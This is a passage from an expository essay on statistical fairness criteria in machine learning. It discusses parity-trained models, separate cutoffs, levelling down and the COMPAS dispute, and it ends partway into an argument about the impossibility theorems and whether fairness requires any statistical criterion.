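They generated 2,000 imaginary job applicants, about half of them women. The men had 11 years of work experience on average and the women had 5. The women also had longer hair, which had played no part in past hiring. Past hiring depended only on experience and some luck. Under the formula they used, an applicant with 9 years of experience had a 5% chance of being hired, one with 11 years had an 88% chance, and one with 12 years had a 99% chance. (As printed, the formulas give longer hair to the group with *more* experience. This contradicts the text, so it is presumably a slip.)

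The researchers fitted two models to 70% of the applicants and tested them on the rest. Accuracy here is the share of test applicants for whom a model's decision matched the employer's.

| Model | Accuracy | Women's hiring rate as a share of men's |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness constraint | 0.96 | 26% |
| Trained for parity, without seeing sex when it predicts | 0.74 | 105% |

The unconstrained model hires everyone above a certain level of experience. The other model comes from a disparate learning process designed by Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues and, once trained, uses only experience and hair length. Since long hair is a sign that an applicant is a woman, the training process equalizes the rates by counting long hair in an applicant's favour. As a result, the model rejects several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom the employer would have hired, and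 accepts some long-haired men with too little experience.

The fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the second model is unfair. If women have less experience because employers used to turn them away, there may be good reasons to depart from past hiring. But those reasons don't support rejecting a highly experienced woman because her hair is short. She belongs to the group the constraint was meant to help, and she loses her job offer because of the constraint. An auditor who looks only at the two hiring rates would miss her rejection.

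### Why separate cutoffs do better

An employer can also reach parity by using sex openly, with one cutoff for women and another for men. To see why this is more accurate, let *p* be the probability that an applicant is a true positive case, given everything in the file and the applicant's sex. Accepting this person is correct with probability *p*, and rejecting them is correct with probability 1 − *p*. Accepting instead of rejecting therefore changes the expected number of correct decisions by

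*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

Suppose parity requires the employer to hire 100 women. It gets the most decisions right by hiring the 100 women with the highest *p*. If it replaces a woman at 0.9 with a woman at 0.6, it loses 2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.6 correct decisions on average. The same is true for the men, so the best rule is a cutoff on *p* for each sex. A model that isn't given an applicant's sex can match this rule only if sex can be inferred from the rest of the file. Otherwise it has to favour applicants whose files resemble women's, and it passes over some better-qualified women.

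Lipton and colleagues prove this for exact parity and for looser requirements on the ratio of selection rates. They show that it also holds under a "do no harm" rule, by which nobody in the disadvantaged group loses a place the unconstrained model would have given them. The proof assumes that the employer knows the true probabilities, which may be hard to estimate for a small group.

They then used about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. An unconstrained model trained on the altered records had a selection-rate ratio of 71.4%. Zafar's method raised it to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and about 100% with a loss of accuracy of less than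 1%. Zafar's method also changed 43 students from accepted to rejected, including five women whose files resembled those of male applicants.

The results on five public datasets were similar. The last column gives the ratio that separate cutoffs reached when their accuracy matched that of the model trained for parity.

| What the model predicts | Groups | No constraint | Trained for parity | Separate cutoffs |
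| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Customer subscribes | Marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default | Sex | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employee leaves | Marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customer leaves | Marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

In predictions of income and credit card default, training for parity left the groups slightly further from parity. These results are stronger evidence against one method than against parity itself. It is also unclear why anyone would be owed an equal predicted rate of default.

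Separate cutoffs aren't obviously fair either. A man with nine years of experience might lose out to a woman with six, and whether he has a legitimate complaint depends partly on why women have less experience. Race-norming, which Congress banned in 1991, worked much the same way. But even someone sure that women are owed an equal hiring rate has reason to prefer separate cutoffs to hiring by hair length, even though both methods equalize the hiring rates.

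### Meeting the criteria in bad faith

Zafar and colleagues were trying to help, but Dwork and colleagues consider people who would meet independence while trying to harm one of the groups. A company could deliberately choose unqualified members of a group, then cite their failures to justify excluding the group later. In a milder version, some firms reportedly interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors who count those interviews, but take less care to invite candidates who could compete for the job.

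An advertiser could also show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but choose people likely to want the product in one group and people unlikely to want it in the other. Nearly all the customers would then come from the first group. Selecting equal shares can also disadvantage a group through ignorance. Suppose the most talented students in one community study engineering, while those in another study finance. An employer that recruits equally from both communities, but only among finance students, will miss the most talented students in the first.

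*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, says that several criteria can be gamed in this way, independence especially easily. Criteria that use the actual outcome rule out some tricks, such as hiring carelessly in one group. But our original lender, which approves 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group, could choose which four creditworthy people to reject in the second group based on who had joined a tenants' union, and the true positive rates would still be equal.

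A lender can use a different trick to satisfy calibration within groups. The lender's scores for the second group were 0.8 for 20 people, 0.2 for another 20 and 0 for the remaining 60. Suppose it throws away that group's files and gives all 100 people a score of 0.2. Since 20 of them would repay, the new scores are perfectly calibrated. They also fall below the cutoff of 0.5, so the lender now rejects the whole group, including the 16 creditworthy people it used to approve. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel compare this trick to *redlining*, in which banks refused to lend in certain neighbourhoods regardless of an applicant's finances.

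Calibration can mislead an honest user too. Castro, in *Just Machines*, imagines a tool called ASTROLABE that labels defendants "low risk" or "high risk". Among both Black and white defendants, police later rearrest 20% of the low-risk group and 80% of the high-risk group. But some people reoffend without being rearrested. If police caught every Black reoffender but only four in five white reoffenders, the true reoffending rates for white defendants would be 25% and 100%. Each label would then mean a lower risk of reoffending for Black defendants than for white ones, even though the tool is calibrated for rearrest.

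(Castro also reports that Black defendants who aren't rearrested are twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled high risk, at 2/15 and 1/15. Those figures divide by *all* defendants in each group. Among defendants who aren't rearrested, the rates are 40/120 and 10/90, so the correct ratio is three to one.)

### One distribution, two stories

So far each criterion has needed its own counterexample, and someone could always propose a new criterion. Hardt and colleagues constructed a pair of situations, one with a group-adjusted score and one with a wealth score, that is a counterexample to every criterion that uses only group, outcome and score. To keep the formulas short, let group *A* and outcome *Y* each be 1 or −1, with *Y* = 1 for people who would repay. Half the applicants belong to each group.

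In the *profiling* story, 88% of the first group would repay and 12% of the second. The lender also has a financial record *X*, which equals *Y* plus random noise from a standard normal distribution. With these numbers, knowing the group contributes 2*A* to the log-odds of repayment (the logarithm of the chance of repaying divided by the chance of not repaying), and the record contributes 2*X*. The most accurate score is therefore

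*R* = *A* + *X*, with P(*Y* = 1 | *R*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*R*))

Two applicants have the same record, *X* = 0.5. The applicant in the first group gets a score of 1.5, which means a 95% chance of repaying, while the applicant in the second group gets −0.5, which means a 27% chance. The lender treats them differently only because of their groups.

In the *wealth* story, the score is the applicant's wealth. Hardt and colleagues give wealth in each group the same distribution that *R* had for that group in the profiling story, and they make the chance of repayment depend on wealth by the same formula as before. Two applicants can still score 1.5 and −0.5, but now the scores differ because one applicant is richer.

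The two stories have the same group sizes, the same distribution of scores within each group, and the same chance of repayment at each score. These facts determine the joint distribution of group, score and repayment, so every rate that an auditor could calculate is the same in both stories. For example, the score in each story meets sufficiency and violates separation.

To correct the scores so that they meet separation, the lender stops using applicants' group in the profiling story and relies on the financial record, but in the wealth story it has to start using group, by subtracting *A* from each applicant's wealth. The two applicants with a 95% and a 27% chance of repaying then both score 0.5. Hardt and colleagues describe this correction as a kind of affirmative action.

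If only one of the original scores is fair, any criterion based on the joint distribution will misclassify one of them. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the features can also have the same distribution in both stories. Someone has to find out what the features mean and what causes what.

The argument depends on the judgment that one score is fairer than the other. A person who thinks lenders should always use the most accurate score will accept both, and a person who thinks the gap in wealth is itself an injustice may reject both. Despite this argument, a criterion could be enough for fairness if it were so strict that neither score met it. But even a very strict comparison between groups can't rule out treating both badly.

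### Parity by making people worse off

A lender that rejects everybody meets independence and separation exactly. Our lender could meet independence less drastically by cutting its approvals in the first group from 50 to 20. Both selection rates would then be 0.2, but the lender would turn away 30 more people, about 24 of whom would have repaid, and nobody in the second group would benefit.

A system can meet a fairness criterion by making one group worse off without helping the other, which philosophers call *levelling down*. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital could label more borderline Black patients as high risk, which would catch more cancers but also lead to some unnecessary scans. If a gap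 remained after the hospital had done this as far as it reasonably could, it could close the gap by relabelling some white patients as low risk. More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

Mittelstadt and colleagues explain that parity requires two groups' rates to match but doesn't specify at what level. Developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least when the model was unsure about it, and both groups include such cases. The most accurate way to reach parity is therefore to raise one group's rate and lower the other's until they meet in between. Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this happen when they ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360.

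The disadvantaged group did gain in those tests, but whether the other group's loss was necessary depends on the setting. A lender with money for only 70 loans can't approve more people in one group without approving fewer in the other, whereas a hospital with enough scanners can detect more cancers in one group without detecting fewer in another. More worryingly, Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues cite, found that most fairness methods in computer vision narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate for *every* group.

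Requiring equal false positive rates can also lead to levelling down. In one case Castro describes, a court decides whom to detain before trial, and men are more likely than women to commit violent offences if released. Suppose a single cutoff wrongly flags 20 of every 100 harmless men and 5 of every 100 harmless women. If the court equalises these rates by lowering the cutoff for women, it jails 15 more of every 100 harmless women and releases no men.

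A real legal settlement also allowed levelling down. In 2022, Meta settled a lawsuit by the US Justice Department over how it delivered housing advertisements, and agreed to bring the mix of people who saw each advertisement closer to the mix eligible to see it. Meta had to get at least 91.7% of the larger advertisements close enough that moving less than 10% of views between men and women would match the eligible audience. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta could meet this target by reducing everyone's access. It could also show an advertisement repeatedly to the same people, because the target is based on views, not on how many different people see it.

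Imana and colleagues tested Meta's system by running pairs of identical campaigns, one with the system and one without. The system reduced the disparity but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. This loss was avoidable, since splitting an advertiser's budget between groups instead reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. A simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests another remedy, which is to require the platform to keep the total number of views constant. Without that requirement, enforcing parity in the simulation made men worse off and left women's position unchanged.

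Some egalitarians think that equality is good in itself and that levelling down therefore makes things better in one respect, but they needn't think that it makes a decision fair. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Jackson, Mississippi, could close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. Black and white residents had equal access after the closure because none of them could use the pools, but it would be odd to say that the city had therefore treated Black residents fairly.

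### Complaints that don't compare groups

A person can also object to a decision without comparing themselves to anyone. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, had a false positive rate nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks whether it would be just to jail people before trial because of their scores if there had been no such gap.

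Many people would still object, because detention based on risk takes away someone's freedom for an offence they haven't committed, and arguably fails to respect them as a person who can choose not to commit it. The defendant may also be unable to understand or challenge the score. If the state owes every defendant an explanation and a hearing, it wrongs them all equally by providing neither. In a survey that Narayanan cites, Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a certain crime and spending a certain time in jail. Stevenson and Mayson concluded that even short detention does such grave harm that no existing tool can identify the people who should be detained.

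Hiring tools raise a similar problem. When journalists digitally added glasses or a bookshelf to an applicant's video interview, one assessment tool gave the applicant a much higher score. Narayanan has called such tools elaborate random number generators. A true random number generator would satisfy independence and separation perfectly, so a vendor could pass a bias audit with a product that doesn't work. Applicants would still have to perform for a machine to get a job, which Narayanan considers demeaning.

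Castro explains such failures with the idea of *formal fairness*, the equal and impartial application of a rule. A criterion can help test whether a tool applies the rule "label as high risk those who would be rearrested" equally to everyone, but it can't test whether that is a good rule for deciding who goes to jail.

One could reply that these are complaints about justice, and that fairness concerns only how people are treated relative to one another. In that narrow sense, the imagined version of COMPAS might be fair and still wrong to use. But a judge who learned only that a tool was "fair" in this sense would know much less than the word suggests. Even in this sense, the women rejected by the model that hired by hair length can still complain of unfairness, since they can compare themselves to the people who got the jobs.

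Narayanan argues that treating the statistical properties of an algorithm as an answer to questions about justice is "effectively a category error", because justice depends on the whole institution that makes the decision. This seems too strong, since Narayanan also accepts that gaps in error rates can alert people to discrimination by the institution, and credits campaigners with getting companies to fix some discriminatory systems. If error rates can be evidence about the institution, the mistake is to treat them as enough to decide whether it is just.

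### Adding more conditions

Defenders of the criteria can accept all these cases and reply that fairness requires more than one condition. The simplest proposal is to combine criteria. Requiring separation as well as independence would exclude the lender that draws lots in one group. But when base rates differ, most combinations are impossible except in special cases. Any combination also depends only on the joint distribution, so it can't distinguish the profiling story from the wealth story. Castro instead recommends using criteria together as a warning sign. If a calibrated system has unequal false positive rates, the groups probably differ in some underlying way, and someone should find out whether the system makes an existing injustice worse.

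A related proposal is to require equal selection rates among people who are alike in some respect, such as education. This allows selection rates to differ overall if education explains the difference, but somebody has to decide that education is an acceptable reason for treating people differently. *Classification* warns that an employer could discriminate by demanding more education than the job needs. Comparing only people with equal education would then conceal the discrimination.

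Dwork and colleagues propose a condition on individuals. It starts with a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision. For a yes-or-no decision, the condition is

|P(approve *x*) − P(approve *y*)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*)

If two applicants are at a distance of 0.1 and one has an 80% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%. If the distance between job applicants depends only on experience, two women with 12 years each are at distance 0 and must have the same chance, even if their hair differs. The condition also prevents a company from deliberately choosing the worst candidates in one group, provided the distance reflects qualifications.

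The moral choice is now how to measure the distance between two people. Someone must decide, for example, whether a woman with nine years of experience and a career break is similar to a man with 12 years. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator might impose the distance measure or a civil rights organization might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision. They call justifying it one of the most challenging parts of their approach. A lender can always meet the condition by giving everyone the same chance, including no chance at all, so the condition doesn't prevent levelling down.

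Treating similar people alike doesn't guarantee fair treatment of groups either. "Fairness Through Awareness" gives an example in which a minority makes up a tenth of the population. People count as similar if their credit scores are both low or both high, and 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority have low scores. A hostile lender could show everyone with a low score an insulting advertisement. This would treat similar people alike but drive away most of the minority and few of the majority. For such cases, the paper suggests requiring equal rates between the groups and strictly requiring similar treatment of similar people only within each group. This amounts to preferential treatment, which also needs a moral defence.

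Causal conditions address the problem of the two stories directly. *Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed, requires that a decision about someone would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group. In practice, as Castro explains, this excludes any feature that group membership affects. The group-adjusted score therefore fails, and so does the wealth score if race affects wealth. Someone who wants to allow the wealth score but forbid the group-adjusted score has to say that race may influence a lending decision through wealth but not directly. That is a moral claim about whether lenders may rely on unequal wealth. They also need evidence from outside the data about which story is true.

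Castro argues that even a counterfactually fair tool can be unfair. An imaginary tool called SUNDIAL labels defendants high risk if they are mischievous and know the law, and race affects neither trait. But because of how police choose whom to arrest, every innocent defendant with both traits is Black, so all the tool's false positives are Black. One could blame the police instead of the tool, so Castro supposes that the court could have used another tool that didn't put Black defendants at this disadvantage. The case is contrived, but it shows that the choice between available tools can be unfair even when race has no causal effect on what the chosen tool measures.

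To avoid levelling down, Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend *minimum rate constraints*, which require a system to reach a certain standard for every group. For example, a hospital might have to detect at least 85% of future cancers in each group, Black patients and white patients. It can then improve the worse rate and has no reason to lower the better one. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) similarly finds, in a model of lending-type decisions, that giving more weight to closing the gap between groups can reduce acceptances in the advantaged group, whereas under a criterion named after Rawls, no group's acceptance rate falls.

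Somebody still has to decide which rate matters, how high the minimum should be and how many unnecessary scans are acceptable to detect one more cancer. Unlike the parity criteria, a minimum doesn't compare the groups. It is based on the view that patients are owed a certain standard of care whatever other patients receive.

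## The impossibility theorems and what they show about fairness

In 2016 several groups of researchers proved that the most popular combinations of fairness criteria are impossible to satisfy in nearly all real cases. Much of the interest in their results came from a dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica had called racially biased. Many people now call the results "the impossibility of fairness".

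### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), scores each defendant from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014, and checked court and jail records for new arrests within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, so "positive" means something bad here, unlike in the lending example. Their tables include 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants.

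| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate: arrested again, out of all | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: medium or high score, out of those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: low score, out of those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value: arrested again, out of those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two middle rows, and Northpointe based its defence on the last one. equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, a summary of the company's reply, objects that the reporters used statistics that don't account for the different base rates. According to ProPublica, Northpointe also argued that the wrong predictions were of "no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency". A judge might agree, because judges see only the score, but a defendant who wouldn't have reoffended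 has reason to disagree.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also rejected the charge, though they weren't endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk tools in sentencing. They applied psychologists' standards for testing bias, which don't count a difference in average scores as bias. In their data, police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores, 53% and 56% of those with medium scores, and 73% and 75% of those with high scores. Each label therefore meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups, though the gap was wider for low scores.

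They also objected that the reporters had grouped medium scores with high ones. But the gap remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as positive, with Black defendants three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly given a high score. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) makes a stronger criticism. It found that a mistake in building the dataset had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changes the predictive values, which Northpointe favoured, but has little effect on the error rates, which ProPublica favoured.

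### The equation that connects the two sides

Chouldechova showed that ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's constrain each other. The equation relating them follows from the prediction table in three steps. For a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, PPV is the positive predictive value, FPR is the false positive rate and FNR is the false negative rate.

1. The group has *pN* actual positives. The algorithm finds a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives *pN*(1 − FNR) true positives.
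2. Of the people it predicts to be positive, a share PPV are true positives and a share 1 − PPV are false ones. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. With a PPV of 0.8, for example, there is one false positive for every four true ones.
3. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the number of actual negatives, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate.

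The *N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Our lender has a PPV of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both groups, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.2. The equation gives

- first group: (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.2
- second group: (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 0.05

which are the rates in the original tables. The last two factors are the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the first factor. If two groups have different base rates and the same PPV, they can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

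The one exception is a lender that makes no bad loans. If it approved 40 creditworthy people from the first group and 16 from the second, the PPV would be 1, the false positive rate 0 and the false negative rate 0.2 in both groups. The 2016 version of Chouldechova's paper excludes this case by requiring a PPV between 0 and 1, but the 2017 version states the result without that condition.

Broward County isn't an exception, so Northpointe was right that equal predictive value made some gap in error rates unavoidable. But the equation doesn't determine how large each gap must be. If the PPV and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, their base rates would have made the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also detected 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones. Chouldechova calculated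 that both the PPVs and the false positive rates could have been equal only if the tool had missed about 70% of Black reoffenders.

Equal PPV, which Northpointe relied on, is also different from calibration, which Flores and colleagues relied on. Chouldechova treated equal PPV as a consequence of calibration in 2016 and corrected this in 2017. If a lender has perfectly calibrated scores but approves everybody, its PPV for each group equals that group's base rate, so the two PPVs in our example are 0.5 and 0.2. Calibration's incompatibility with equal error rates therefore needs a separate proof.

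### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, supplied one. They consider three conditions on a score between 0 and 1:

- The score is calibrated within groups.
- People who turn out positive have the same average score in both groups (*balance for the positive class*).
- People who turn out negative have the same average score in both groups (*balance for the negative class*).

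The last two conditions are versions of equal error rates for scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. With perfect prediction, everyone gets a correct score of 0 or 1. With equal base rates, giving everyone the base rate as their score meets all three conditions, though a more informative score may still violate them.

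The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of a group's actual negatives and *y* the average score of its actual positives. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal its base rate, because among people with any given score, that same share turn out positive. So

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

The balance conditions require *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups. If *p* differs between the groups, this is possible only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

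Our lender's scores are calibrated, and applicants who would repay have an average score of 0.68 in both groups. Those who wouldn't repay have an average score of 0.32 in the first group and 0.08 in the second, as the equation implies. The lender can't fix this with a better algorithm unless its predictions are perfect. The proof doesn't depend on how anyone arrived at the scores, so it also applies to a loan officer who estimates each applicant's chances by intuition.

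Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must predict almost perfectly, unless the base rates are almost equal. Suppose the lender keeps its scores calibrated and keeps *y* equal in both groups. By the equation above, the two values of *x* can then be within 0.01 of each other only if *y* is at least 0.987.

### How close a score can come

If a score can't satisfy both separation and sufficiency exactly, a lender might look for the best compromise. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how far a score departs from each criterion and find that the possible pairs of departures form a convex region.

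Suppose a lender tosses a coin for each applicant, recording the usual calibrated score on heads and "unknown" on tails. The usual scores meet sufficiency but violate separation. The "unknown" label meets separation because everyone gets the same label, but it violates sufficiency because 50% of one group and 20% of the other would repay. On Benger and Ligett's measure, the mixture has half the separation violation of the usual scores and half the sufficiency violation of the "unknown" label. Another compromise may do better, and Benger and Ligett suggest that giving up a little calibration can sometimes greatly reduce the gap in error rates.

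This smooth trade-off depends on the data containing all the predictive information that group membership could add. If a lender deletes group membership, such as race, from its files and the remaining data reveal too little about it, no score based on those files can meet sufficiency. In the extreme case of blank files, the lender has to give everyone the same score, and that score would correspond to a base rate of 50% in one group and 20% in another.

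Benger and Ligett also describe an exception to the usual claim that separation and sufficiency conflict. Each person tosses a coin three times. The coin lands heads half the time in one group and a quarter of the time in the other. The outcome is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the prediction is the number of heads. People with the same sequence have the same number of heads whatever their group, so the prediction satisfies separation. Among people with the same number of heads, every possible order is equally likely in both groups, so it also satisfies sufficiency. It does so even though the groups have different distributions of outcomes and the prediction is imperfect, since one head could come from any of three sequences. The exception requires an outcome with more than two values, so it doesn't apply when a court wants to predict whether someone will reoffend.

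Their measure is also an average, so it gives little weight to small groups. A compromise between two criteria isn't necessarily fairer than meeting one of them. If defendants are owed both, a compromise may only spread the violations across both criteria.

### The theorem without the word "fairness"

Kleinberg and colleagues call their three conditions "fairness conditions", but their result can be stated without mentioning fairness. They proved that if two groups have different base rates and an imperfect score is calibrated in both, then the groups' average scores will differ among people who have the predicted outcome, among those who don't, or both.

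This is a fact about averages, and it holds even for things that nobody can treat unfairly. Suppose it rains on half the days in one town and on a fifth of the days in another. A forecaster uses the lender's scores as chances of rain, so the forecasts are calibrated in both towns. On dry days, the average forecast is 32% in the wetter town and 8% in the drier one. The forecaster hasn't wronged the wetter town, and it would be strange to conclude from this difference that forecasts can't be fair.

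Chouldechova says that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Others have drawn more pessimistic conclusions from the same mathematics. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) quotes Richard Berk and colleagues, who wrote that "total fairness cannot be achieved". Green also writes that an algorithm that is fair by one standard "will inevitably be unfair along another standard".

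Green and Hu (2018), in *The Myth in the Methodology*, describe talk of the "impossibility of fairness" as "mistaking the map for the territory". They write that the theorems rule out "the perfect balance of three specific group-based statistical measures". They worry that the phrase gives people an excuse, because a court told that every option is provably unfair may conclude that all options are equally legitimate and stop asking which one it can justify. The theorems would then seem to vindicate ProPublica and absolve Northpointe at the same time. Green and Hu think the results rule out easy answers but leave open whether some answers are right.

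They are right about the name, but this doesn't refute the pessimists. The pessimists could say that fairness does require each of the criteria, and that the proof therefore applies to fairness itself. The proof doesn't show that fairness requires them, however, so the pessimists would have to argue for that separately.

### The missing premise

The pessimistic argument depends on the moral premise that each of the incompatible criteria is a requirement of fairness, so that violating any one of them is unfair to somebody. With this premise, the conclusion follows, at least when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, similarly argues that people who speak of a "fairness tradeoff" assume that both sides of the tradeoff capture something important. Long argues that equal false positive rates aren't a measure of fairness.

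The theorem shows that fairness is impossible only if fairness requires every statistical criterion. Green says that each definition "captures a normatively desirable principle", but a hiring process can lack something desirable, such as a quick reply to every applicant, without being unfair. Green and Hu come surprisingly close to saying that fairness does require every criterion when they write that the procedural and statistical accounts of fairness are each "necessary", but they reject the impossibility that would follow. They presumably mean that a fair decision maker has to consider unequal effects on groups, which is possible whatever the base rates are.

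The best argument for the premise starts with people who seem to have legitimate complaints. COMPAS was badly calibrated by sex. ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. A judge who reads "high risk" the same way for everyone will overestimate the danger from these women. A woman who stays in jail because of this can complain that the court treated her as more dangerous than the evidence showed.

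The complaint about error rates is made from the position of defendants who wouldn't have reoffended. In Broward County, such defendants had a 45% chance of a medium or high score if they were Black and a 23% chance if they were white. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that people in this position "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". Chouldechova shows how this gap can lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk label adds a fixed amount to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher false positive rate serve longer on average than those in the other group, by that amount times the gap in false positive rates. With six months added, the gap of 21 percentage points comes to about five and a half weeks. Differences in criminal record don't fully explain the gap. After adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and seriousness of the charge, Chouldechova found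 that the odds of a false positive were still 1.7 times as high for Black defendants.

The impossibility of meeting both criteria doesn't by itself show that fairness can't require both. A person who has promised to be in two places at noon will wrong somebody, because being unable to keep both promises doesn't cancel either one. A court might be in the same position. But each promise binds because somebody made it, and the pessimist needs an equally good reason to think that fairness requires each criterion.

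A group's error rate depends partly on who else is in the group, which weakens the case for equal error rates. We can apply our lender's numbers to a court by replacing "would repay" with "would reoffend" and approval with detention. The court wrongly detains 10 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend and 4 of the 80 in the second, so the false positive rates are 0.2 and 0.05. Of those 80, 60 have a score of 0. If the police stopped arresting those 60, the second group's rate would rise to 4/20, or 0.2, and the gap would disappear. The police could also close the gap by arresting 150 more people from the first group who pose no risk, since 10/200 is 0.05. The court would treat the original first-group defendants the same way in both cases, so it is hard to see how their complaint against the court could depend on whether the police had arrested these other people.

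This suggests that the inequality in false positive rates may not be what wrongs the harmless defendants who are detained, in which case fairness doesn't require equal rates. Their detention may still be unfair, since they may have a good complaint about being jailed on a prediction at all, or about whatever raised their scores.

If fairness doesn't require all of the conflicting criteria, the theorem doesn't show that unfairness is unavoidable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hedden thinks calibration within groups is the only one of them that fairness requires, and he defends this view with an imaginary case about coins. On his view, a calibrated score could be fair despite unequal error rates. Another option is to require equal error rates but not equal predictive value, which Chouldechova thinks may be preferable in some cases. These two views give opposite advice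 about COMPAS.

### Looking beyond the single decision

Green instead proposes changing the circumstances that make the conflict matter. The criteria conflict because one group has a higher base rate, and the conflict does harm because a high score leads to something bad, such as jail. Green attributes the difference in reoffending rates between Black and white Americans to past and present discrimination. A court with perfect predictions would satisfy all the criteria but still detain a larger share of Black defendants. In Green's view, it would be punishing them for conditions that injustice had created.

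Green therefore proposes two kinds of reform. The *relational response* reduces the differences between groups before anyone makes a decision, for instance through better access to education, welfare and housing, all of which reduce crime. The *structural response* makes the decision less damaging. Courts could detain fewer people regardless of their scores, or offer high-risk defendants support instead of detaining them. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms may help modestly with such reforms, for example by finding people whose criminal records are eligible for expungement.

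Neither response avoids the theorem mathematically. If the relational response succeeded completely, the base rates would be equal, which is one of the exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues identified. The structural response leaves the criteria incompatible but reduces the harm of violating them. Green largely concedes this, writing that without these harms the impossibility would not arise or "would not be so concerning". Green's argument is still a useful correction to the view that a court can only choose between two formulas.

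The proposal is less helpful to a judge who has to decide a defendant's case today, under existing laws and social conditions. It also leaves some conflicts permanently unresolved. Defendants under 25 may reoffend more often than older ones even in a just society, and a court would then face the same incompatibility between age groups. Green's procedure returns to the usual statistical methods when a difference doesn't reflect social hierarchy and the decision doesn't worsen such a hierarchy. The court would still have to decide which criteria, if any, it owed to the younger defendants.

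## Whether fairness requires any statistical criterion

Fairness might require a criterion even if meeting it doesn't guarantee fairness. A fair trial requires an impartial judge, for example, but a trial with one is still unfair if the evidence is forged. If fairness required equal selection rates, every lender that approved groups at different rates would be acting unfairly, whatever else it did right. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden considers eleven criteria, three for risk scores and eight for yes-or-no predictions, and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

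Hedden notes that leading researchers call statistical criteria "definitions of fairness", although they clearly aren't definitions in the strict sense. Hedden suggests reading these researchers charitably, as proposing conditions that fairness requires. This reading helps answer Lipton and Steinhardt's complaint, because people can argue about what fairness requires, whereas anyone can stipulate a definition. But it also means that a counterexample can prove the researchers wrong.

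### People, coins and rooms

The argument has three premises:

1. If fairness requires a criterion, no perfectly fair algorithm violates it.
2. A certain algorithm that predicts coin tosses is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm violates ten of the eleven criteria.

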